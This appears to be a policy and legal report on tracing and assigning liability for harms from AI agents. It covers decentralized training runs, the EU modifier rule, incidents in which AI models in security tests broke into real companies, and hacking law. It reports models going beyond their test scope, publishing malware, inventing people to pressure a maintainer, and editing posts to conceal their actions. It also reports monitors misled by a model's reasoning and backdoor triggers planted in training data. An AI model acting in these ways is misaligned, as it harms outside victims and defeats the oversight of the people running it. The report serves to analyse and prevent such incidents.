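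Harmful acts involve models that are already trained, so knowing where a model was trained rarely helps to find the attacker. Training records matter when a model's developer is unknown, or when a participant in the training may have sabotaged it.

Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, and the chips normally share every adjustment with one another. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over typical home upload speeds would take 5,000 years.

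The usual solution is to communicate less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own data for a number of steps, then reports how far its parameters have moved. In its simplest form, the rule for combining the reports is:

new shared value = old shared value − α × average of (old shared value − each site's value)

Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50, and three sites move it to 0.44, 0.47 and 0.47. The average movement is 0.04, so with α set to 1 the new shared value is 0.46. Every site then starts the next round from that value. In experiments cited by Epoch AI, sites could work alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss in performance.

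Sites can also send less data each time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which participants worked alone for 30 steps, then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, in a rough 2-bit form. This made the messages more than 146 times smaller. Each participant stored what it had left out and added it to later rounds.

These methods require every site to have a copy of the model, which may not fit on a home computer. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) divided their model into seven consecutive stages. Each contributor's machine held one stage and passed compressed results to the next, so most contributors could take part with consumer graphics cards.

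### The scale of the largest runs

The table compares four training runs conducted over the internet. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The estimates for Consilience, Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B use a common rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter for each token of training text. The figure for INTELLECT-1 comes from Epoch AI.

| Run and organiser | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Who could take part |
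|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants, with up to 112 H100 chips |
| Consilience, Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Pluralis-8B, Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone; 330 contributors' machines over 40 days |
| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with at least eight B200 chips |

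Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet at the end of 2025 were about 1,000 times smaller than those for frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, released in 2026, is still within Epoch AI's range for those internet runs. It scores about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

Some claims of larger runs should be read carefully. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports training a 107-billion-parameter model for "decentralized clusters". The run used 160 chips for only 4,000 steps, on a network deliberately slowed to imitate a poor connection. This was a useful test of the method, but it wasn't a long training run on machines held by scattered owners.

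Companies can also distribute training among their own data centres, and these runs can be much larger. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites about 1,000 kilometres apart at more than 96% of single-site speed. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites, though Epoch AI expects developers to build bigger single sites first.

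The compute used to train models over the internet was growing about 20-fold a year in Epoch AI's data, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that organisers can gather enough machines this decade. A network with the peak computing power of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is roughly 40 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B and comparable to the amount used for GPT-4, so scattered groups don't have to reach the frontier to produce a model that attackers would find useful.

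### Who could trace or stop a distributed run

When one company trains a model at several sites, few records disappear, because the company still has the code, the logs and the chips. Sites in different countries may, however, put parts of the evidence under different laws. Stopping the run could be harder than finding it. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes clusters that send their updates to a central synchroniser, which carries on without any cluster that fails to report. Google designed this for broken hardware, but the synchroniser would presumably also carry on without a cluster that a court had closed. To end such a run, a government would need to reach the synchroniser or the company.

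When a model is trained over the internet by scattered participants, no single owner has a full set of records, but the run leaves more evidence than the word "permissionless" suggests. In the Covenant-72B run, each participant uploaded updates to a storage account with Cloudflare, a network services company, and software called a validator scored the updates and chose which ones to use. Participants earned rewards through a public blockchain. Investigators could therefore ask Cloudflare for account details and trace the rewards to an exchange that has verified its customers' identities. Cloudflare could also close the storage accounts, though the participants could move to another company.

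Pluralis Research had more control over its run. One of its services admitted each machine and assigned it to a stage, and another monitored the machine's activity. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times, so if Pluralis had stopped admitting machines, the run would gradually have lost the ones it had. No contributor could assemble the model from a single stage. But Pluralis also ran the service that saved copies of the model during training, and if that service saved all seven stages, the company could presumably assemble the model. Avraham and colleagues say the training software can work without these managed services, so a group that wanted fewer records could omit them.

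The same records could help identify a saboteur. The Covenant-72B validator measured whether an update improved the model on small samples of text, and the system limited the influence of unusually large updates. These checks should catch crude vandalism, but they could miss a participant who trained the model to misbehave only when its input contained a rare phrase, because ordinary samples wouldn't contain the phrase. If someone discovered the problem later, investigators would need the old updates to identify who introduced it, but the participants controlled the accounts that stored those updates.

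Governance proposals often assume that training happens in a few large data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that these are easy to detect and belong to a small number of companies. Epoch AI concludes that if enforcement depends on large data centres, regulators will be unable to control some models trained across scattered machines. For now, those models are well below the frontier.

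### What chips and electricity can show

When software logs are missing, investigators can still try to trace the hardware. Sales records can show who bought a batch of advanced chips, and serial numbers can link a seized chip to a particular sale. Each resale makes a chip harder to trace, and shops sell consumer graphics cards to anyone. A purchase record also can't show who used the chip later.

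A location check can test whether a chip is where its owner claims. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,000 kilometres. A fast reply can prove that the chip is near the server, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because the owner can delay a reply. The check works only if the key stays inside the chip, since otherwise another machine could answer.

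Electricity use is good evidence of very large sites but not of small ones. Epoch AI gives a figure of 350 megawatts for xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, before its planned expansion. The 112 chips used to train INTELLECT-1 would have needed less than 0.2 megawatts at about 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, and they were spread over as many as 14 installations. A single server running an open-weight agent may use less power than a fast car charger, and a power company couldn't distinguish it from a cryptocurrency miner's machine.

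All of this is evidence about machines. Suppose a firm bought eight chips, a location check places them in its office, and the meter shows heavy use during an attack. An employee could have been running the agent, or the firm could have been analysing X-rays. Depending on the country's law, the records might justify a search warrant, and the disks could then show what the machine was doing.

### Is the releaser responsible?

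When the operator of an open-weight agent stays hidden, the developer that released the model may be the only party a victim can name. People disagree about whether the developer should be held responsible for the harm.

One reason to hold the developer responsible is that it can foresee the misuse. A developer that publishes a capable hacking model knows that some people will use it to hack, and that they can train away its refusals. A host that makes a mistake can close an account or withdraw the model, but a developer can't recall published weights, so it has to get the decision right the first time. It can test the model before release, while future victims have no say in the decision.

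But open weights also have large benefits, and the releaser can't charge for most of them. Hospitals can analyse records without sending them to another company, and researchers can study how a model works. Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model to investigate the July attack. If releasers had to pay for every crime later committed with their models, many would stop publishing, and defenders would lose access along with attackers.

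Developers who release open weights can also point out that they no longer control the model or see who is using it, and that a criminal who uses it makes a separate decision to commit a crime. This is a good objection to treating them as though they had carried out the attack. It is a weaker objection to holding them responsible for the release itself, because they gave up control voluntarily and knew they couldn't get it back.

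Much therefore depends on what the release added. If equally capable weights were already freely available, the attacker could have used those, and withholding one more model would have prevented little. Withholding a model matters more if it would be the first open one able to break into well-defended companies without help. A duty to test for such abilities and publish the results would apply while the developer could still decide not to release the model, and it wouldn't require the developer to police users for years. Critics could fairly object that tests miss abilities users add later, and that a small developer may not be able to afford good tests.

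When a model is trained over the internet, it is harder to say who released it. Covenant AI is the obvious candidate for Covenant-72B because it organised the training and published the model. A participant who supplied eight chips had no comparable say over the release and could foresee much less about what the finished model would do.

### The EU rule on people who modify a model

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under European Commission guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

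A modifier who can't know or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed figure instead. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu gives this figure as a third of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for those with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The original provider may keep its own duties after the modification.

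For Covenant-72B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train it on some 370 billion more tokens. Covenant AI trained the model to follow instructions on 14.8 billion tokens, which took a little over 1% of the original compute. An outsider who did the same amount of training would be far below the one-third threshold.

The Commission intended this. Its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and even then their obligations are limited, mainly to documenting the change. This is sensible for a small firm that adapts a model to its own business. But removing a model's safeguards can take very little computing power, so the rule would usually not cover someone who makes a model more dangerous and then passes it on.

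A developer outside the EU can affect who counts as its model's provider through its release terms. If another company builds the model into a product for the EU market, the developer is normally the provider. If the developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU, the company that builds the product is the provider instead. These rules determine who must satisfy the regulator, but don't by themselves decide who pays the victim of an attack.

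## Who answers when a contractor causes or enables the harm?

A developer and its contractor can agree who pays when their work goes wrong, but their agreement doesn't limit what a victim may claim from either of them. In 2026, the contractor Irregular ran tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real companies. The developers mostly blamed the test set-up. Anthropic later concluded that its models' behaviour was also at fault.

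### The intrusions during Irregular's tests

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a security-testing company in Tel Aviv whose clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to ComplexDiscovery. It builds simulated company networks and measures how well a model can break into them. In a typical exercise, known as capture the flag, the model has to find hidden information on another machine. Isolation failed on some of these networks, and neither Irregular nor its customers noticed for months.

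After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed its own records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six of those runs.

In four of the six runs, the model attacked the same company, whose website shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from the company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an unreleased research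 model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to four incidents in seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other incidents of similar severity.

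The four developers disclosed very different amounts.

| Developer | Who found the intrusions | Who told the victims | What the developer left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic, in its own review | Anthropic | The victims' names and most of the transcripts |
| OpenAI | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | Someone did, but OpenAI did not say who | The model, the victim's name and the date of the attack |
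| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | What the model did, and when Meta and the victim found out |
| Google | Irregular, which told Google in late July | Google | The victims' names and the version of Gemini |

Anthropic told Irregular about the intrusions on 27 July and contacted the three companies the same day. The two it could reach had not noticed them. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that one of its models had broken into a real website, again because the site had the same name as a fictional target. According to OpenAI (2026), the model found credentials and used them to operate the site. The order of events suggests that the other developers learned of their cases only because Anthropic had looked for its own.

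Meta confirmed an intrusion on 5 August. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), it blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. NPR (2026) reported that Meta would not say more about what the model did. A source quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said that the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Two days after the disclosure, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to ask Meta when it had detected the attack, when it had told the victim, whether it had informed any federal agency and whether there had been earlier cases.

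Google waited longest to disclose its incidents publicly. They happened in May and Irregular reported them in late July, but Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked in September. Gemini had guessed passwords to enter one company's system and used credentials from public repositories to enter two others. Google told the three companies and federal authorities, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*. Google thought public disclosure was unnecessary because the model had done no harm, and compared the episode to a "bug bounty" programme, in which a company invites outsiders to look for its security flaws and rewards them for finding any. The comparison is weak because none of the three companies had invited anyone to look.

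### Irregular's post-mortem

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published on 14 August, attributes the clash of names to "human oversight" and says that internet access was unintentionally available. It also says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that logs of simulated hacking are full of suspicious activity even when nothing is wrong. These are plausible reasons why staff missed the intrusions. But Irregular gives no total for either incidents or simulations, so outsiders can't use the rate to work out how many victims there were.

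Irregular also says that the public disclosures all refer to one issue, from "a single evaluation scenario", and are "not materially separate incidents". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. The PyPI case had nothing to do with a clash of names. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, saying that incidents can be separate even if they share a root cause.

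Woodward also complained that Irregular had given three incompatible explanations for the clash of names: a mistake by its staff, the obscurity of the real site, and the constant creation of new sites. The first two seem compatible, since an obscure site is easier to overlook. His better criticism is that the post gives no dates and no criteria that an outsider could use to check the improvements. The Record's article also wrongly states that Irregular didn't say whether anyone had told the victims. The post says twice that they were told, but not who told them or when.

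In early August, The Record asked Irregular whether other clients had been affected, and a spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and declined to give details (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's incidents became public six weeks later. Irregular says it had told all relevant developers in late July, so it probably knew about Google's incidents when it declined to answer. It may have owed its customers confidentiality, but its silence meant that the public learned of each case only when a developer chose to confirm it.

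### Was the set-up or the model at fault?

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It had told Claude that it had no internet access and that its task was to break in, so Claude could reasonably have mistaken the real systems it encountered for part of the exercise. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked.

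But the set-up can't explain why some models carried on after seeing evidence that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and never stopped. In two of those runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package would be wrong if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

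Anthropic later tested these explanations by restarting the models from points in the original transcripts with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation led Mythos 5 to mention possible harm more often, but had little effect on its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

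Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented some of the damage in its case.

The research model seemed to have behaved best because it stopped once it realised that its target was real, but it continued in most of the reruns. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said of the Gemini incidents that "the model acted appropriately", as quoted in Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), because it ended each intrusion after recognising a real company. It is encouraging that Gemini stopped all three times, but the reruns suggest that a model that stopped once may not do so again, and Gemini had already broken in each time.

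Anthropic has since withdrawn its strong claims about what the models believed, which it had based on their written reasoning. The revised account is more credible than the July one because it rests on experiments and is less favourable to the company. It is still Anthropic's assessment of its own models, and METR's independent investigation could change it.

Both explanations are therefore partly right, and each makes a different party responsible. Irregular built the environment but could not change how a model reacts to evidence. Anthropic trained the models, wrote the prompts and removed the misuse filters that, according to its own tests, would have blocked the three incidents it first disclosed. It had also described milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models, so it had some warning. Irregular's claim that the incidents reveal nothing notable about the behaviour of any particular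 model doesn't fit these findings.

Irregular shares the blame for the set-up with the developers. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. A source told Sabin (2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*) that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically involve internet access. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence and had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. A developer contributes to the failure if it gives a contractor a hacking model without its usual filters and doesn't check whether the environment is sealed.

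### The UK institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

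In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but said only human vigilance had prevented harm in several cases.

AISI itself detected the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. A week later AISI published the number of actions, the models and the dates, which is much more than Irregular disclosed. Disclosure was easier for AISI because it is a public body and had no customers whose announcements it had to wait for.

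The institute also accepted that its own decisions had contributed. It had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved, and it had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent think that the challenge had no permitted solution. But agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompts don't fully explain the behaviour. No one had told these agents that they were offline, either. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that an agent considered GitHub, the site hosting the project, "genuinely real" and apparently still treated the developers there as part of the test.

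Unsanctioned actions occurred in about 8% of AISI's runs, while Anthropic's first review found intrusions in about one run in 23,500. The figures aren't directly comparable, because AISI counted failed attempts and Anthropic counted successful break-ins. Even so, an evaluator that gives hacking agents an open connection should expect some of them to use it against outsiders.

GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. It worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users they had contacted, and according to Mondaq it suspended the account the agent had created. GitHub could do this because it runs the service, while the maintainer could only refuse the code. Mondaq suggests that breach of a platform's terms may be the most immediate legal claim in such a case, though a court would have to decide whether AISI had accepted terms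 that an agent agreed to under an invented name.

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed their design. It was able to resume most of its work by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### How contracts divide the risk

No contract between Irregular and its customers appears to be public, so outsiders don't know how they divided the risk. The rules developers have since proposed show what such a contract needs to settle.

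The scope of a test should specify which systems the model may attack and what it may do to them. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to state these limits in every prompt as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which still applies if a connection turns out to be open. In that case, the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false and may lead the model to doubt everything else it sees.

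A contract should also make someone responsible for the test environment. Anthropic's conditions require a sealed environment by default, a check before every evaluation and proof that the task can be solved. The tester must monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run and stop it if it goes out of scope. Monitoring reasoning alone isn't enough. When Anthropic tried it, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated also misled them.

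OpenAI said in August that it would review many of the same points with its testers, along with how they handle credentials and when they must report an incident. The ten practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, include evidence and coordination with affected parties. The practices are voluntary, but a developer can make them binding on a contractor by writing them into the contract.

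Records are especially important because the evidence is divided. The developer may have the model's transcripts, while the evaluator has the network logs and configuration history. A commentary in SC Media proposes that the evaluator keep a dated record of every run. The record would show the version of the test environment, the network access actually in force, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, and where to find the remaining evidence.

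The same commentary proposes giving customers a right to learn later that their test was misconfigured. An ordinary notification clause covers what happens in the customer's own test. Under the proposal, the evaluator would also have to tell a customer about a serious defect it found during someone else's test if the customer's runs had used the same system. The customer could then ask which of its past runs were affected.

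Irregular did something like this in July, when Anthropic's discovery led it to warn other customers within days. A contract would require such warnings, which matters most for small customers who might otherwise hear nothing. Good records would also make the answer more reliable. Anthropic missed the January incident at first because it did not realise that one set of runs had been connected to the internet. If every run had included a record of its network access, a simple search could have found that set. The right is of little use, though, if the evaluator has deleted its logs or never recorded each run's configuration.

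A right of audit lets the customer check such records instead of relying on the contractor's summary. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives an idea of what a serious investigation needs. METR has eight weeks, which the two can extend, as well as access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. A developer would need to agree similar terms with its evaluator in advance to find out who had changed a network setting and when.

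An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover another's losses. If a developer pays a victim $2 million for losses from an intrusion, and the evaluator's indemnity to the developer is capped at $500,000, the developer still loses $1.5 million. Even an indemnity without a cap is worth only what the contractor or its insurer can pay. Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025, so a large developer could probably absorb a major claim more easily than Irregular could.

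If an evaluator rents its machines or hires another firm to write the scenarios, the developer has no direct contract with those companies. The developer can require the evaluator to impose its own duties on subcontractors, or to ask permission before hiring them. Otherwise the developer may have a right to logs that the evaluator has no right to obtain.

### Why the contract can't bind the victim

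The company whose website happened to share a fictional target's name isn't bound by Irregular's terms or any limit on its compensation, because it never accepted them. If the company sues the developer, the developer can't defeat the claim simply by showing that Irregular had promised to pay for such accidents. That promise only lets the developer try to recover its money from Irregular afterwards. The general law determines what the company is entitled to.

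The victim usually can't enforce the contract either. If Irregular has promised to tell Anthropic about defects within a day, the hacked company normally can't hold it to that promise. Some legal systems let a contract give rights to an outsider, so developers and evaluators could promise prompt notice to anyone their tests harm. This would help companies like the two that had not noticed Anthropic's models, because they can't complain or replace their passwords until someone tells them.

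Official guidance gives the victims little help. A security executive writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* points out that the US agencies addressed their practices mainly to organisations that train or test agents, and that none of the victims was doing either when the agents reached them. That is fair, although the agencies do tell those organisations to coordinate with affected parties. The executive advises potential victims to keep their own logs where an agent can't alter them, which would at least give them evidence that didn't come from the companies they might sue.

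Even good logs would probably have led first to the machines that ran the tests rather than to a developer. Irregular says that models from several of its customers attacked the same site. The site's owner might have mistaken these attacks for one intruder returning, though they came from competing companies' models. The owner would need Irregular's records as well as its own to divide the damage among those companies.

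### Staff who leak access and suppliers who corrupt data

A contractor's employees may have access that criminals would pay for. Anthropic gives its cyber evaluators models with reduced safeguards, so a stolen or sold login to one could be worth more than an ordinary account, and the host would see only an authorised partner at work. No public case appears to involve an evaluator's employee selling such access, but employees in other industries have sold theirs. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had paid support workers outside the United States to copy customer data. The workers' logins were genuine, but Coinbase's monitoring had caught some of them opening records they had no business reason to see.

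An AI agent, rather than a disloyal employee, can be the source of a leaked credential. In the UK tests, a Mythos 5 agent deliberately left the login for its GitHub account in a public place so that other agents could use it. GPT-5.6 Sol later used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had exposed. An investigator who saw only GitHub's records might have suspected a member of AISI's staff.

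Data suppliers could do harm that is harder to notice. Developers train agents partly in practice environments, which set a task and reward the model for completing it. A supplier could submit environments that reward cheating, and the model might learn to cheat elsewhere. Anthropic tested the effect of such material by training a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The experiment used a concentrated set of bad material, but a single supplier would normally provide only a small share of the training material, so the result doesn't establish what one saboteur could achieve.

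Faulty material is also common without any sabotage. When Anthropic paused changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could obtain by cheating. Anthropic blames how fast it was producing environments. In some cases, human reviewers had wrongly dismissed automated warnings. A supplier who wanted to corrupt a model could hide the sabotage among so many honest mistakes, and a reviewer helping the supplier would leave the same record as a careless one.

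In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. Although the intern was not a contractor, many contractors have comparable access.

### How to tell sabotage from error

The US agencies' definition of a "control incident" covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that if someone hijacked the agent with hidden instructions, or deliberately built a secret trigger into the model, its actions count as instructed. Investigators therefore have to examine the operator's prompt, what the agent read during the task and, if they suspect a trigger, who supplied the training material.

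In the Irregular cases, the public evidence points to error. The fault affected four competing developers, and a saboteur with a grudge against one of them would have had little reason to include the others. It rarely led to an intrusion, and one of the main victims was an obscure website that the models found because of its name. Nobody has identified anyone who gained from the attacks. The transcripts show the models pursuing the tasks they had been given, which makes hidden instructions unlikely.

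This evidence is indirect, and Irregular holds most of what would strengthen it. A change log could show whether someone opened the connection deliberately, whose account was used, and whether the setting dated from the original design. Messages between Irregular and its customers could show whether they had discussed internet access and misunderstood each other, as Anthropic says. Such records could help distinguish an employee who opened the connection shortly before one customer's test, without a work order, and then deleted the log entry from an engineer who had copied an old setting into every test.

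Concealment is usually strong evidence that a person meant to do wrong, as it would be with that deleted entry. It is weaker evidence when an agent could have altered the record. In the UK incident, the Mythos 5 agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless after someone challenged its code, and no person had told it to. Investigators who find a falsified log therefore need a second record that the agent couldn't change, such as GitHub's own copy of the edits, before they accuse an employee of falsifying it.

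## Who is liable in criminal and civil law?

A person who orders an AI agent to break into a computer commits much the same crime as someone who breaks in by hand. If an agent breaks in and nobody wanted it to, the main computer-crime laws in the United States and the United Kingdom probably don't apply, because they require a person with a guilty state of mind. The victim can still seek compensation, usually by showing that a company was careless. No court appears to have decided a case of this kind.

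### Intent in computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised.

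This does not prevent liability in most cases of misuse. The people behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign chose the targets and approved the break-ins, so the fact that Claude did most of the work would not be a defence.

An AI agent can break into a system without anyone having intended it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like a criminal indictment if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The comparison conveys how serious the conduct was, but swapping an employee for the agent changes the most important legal fact. US courts can hold a company responsible for a crime an employee commits in the course of the job. An agent is not a legal person, so it has no criminal intent for a court to attribute to the company. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's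 cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for these attacks under the current statute.

Recklessness doesn't solve the problem. The CFAA makes it an offence to recklessly cause damage, but only for someone who intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. The law firm HSF Kramer explains that the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar limit. Section 1 requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. Section 3 covers someone who is reckless about impairing a computer, and it treats causing an act as doing it. OpenAI's staff did cause the agents to run, but section 3 also requires the person to know that the act is unauthorised. HSF Kramer also thinks the recklessness test would not cover someone who was unaware that an agent would attack another computer.

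Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees about the US statute. Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could plead ignorance, and that a developer whose agents do it again has acted knowingly. This argument has some merit, because ten of UK AISI's 122 test runs included unsanctioned actions, and an evaluator that repeated those tests unchanged should expect about ten more.

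But expecting some run to go wrong is different from knowing that an agent is inside a particular company's server. A delivery firm knows that some of its drivers will speed this year, but that does not mean it knowingly broke the limit in a particular village in March. Kajunju's argument would be stronger against staff who saw an intrusion and let it continue, or who deliberately avoided finding out, which US courts can treat as knowledge. OpenAI's responders learned from the alerts in June and July that agents were misbehaving inside the company's own network, but nothing published shows that anyone there knew the agents were attacking Hugging Face.

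### Who accessed the computer?

Prosecutors and plaintiffs also have to show who accessed the computer. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered this in August 2026 in Amazon v. Perplexity, a case about the AI shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon had told Perplexity that it did not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the store, and Perplexity had declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

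In March, a lower court ordered Perplexity to stop its AI assistant from accessing Amazon's site. The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August because it found Amazon unlikely to win its case. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court held that this means a person. The opinion, as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), calls the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's site. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could expose shoppers to criminal liability for using an assistant.

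The decision is narrow because it concerned a temporary order, depended on how Comet works, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the part of civil law covering negligence and similar wrongs. The digital rights group EFF points out that the court didn't need to consider whether an AI system can have intent.

In a misuse case, the court's reasoning would mostly help developers and hosts, because the person directing the agent is the one using the tool. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for the tool's user, because its staff launched the tests, its systems ran the models, and it had no customer between itself and the agents. OpenAI would then be the party that accessed Hugging Face's computers, but the prosecution would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

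Many commercial agents fall between these cases because the customer sets the task, but the agent runs on the provider's servers and contacts websites from there. Ropes & Gray warns that this design could lead to a different result. Eric Goldman, who publishes the blog where McCarthy wrote, expects courts to examine exactly what each provider does for its users. He expects this to produce inconsistent decisions and high legal costs.

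### California's bar on blaming the AI

On 29 September 2026 Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. The complaint relies on California's anti-hacking statute, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access one. To answer the argument that the agents did the hacking, it cites Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), in force since 1 January. Under the bill's main provision, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

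AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI acted on its own, but plaintiffs must still prove their claims. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the injury or that others share responsibility, as The Indian Express notes, and the statute also lets them present evidence about whether the harm was foreseeable. If a landlord tells an AI agent to chase late rent and it wipes a tenant's email account, the landlord can't defend against the tenant's claim by saying the agent acted on its own, but can argue that no reasonable person would have foreseen the deletion.

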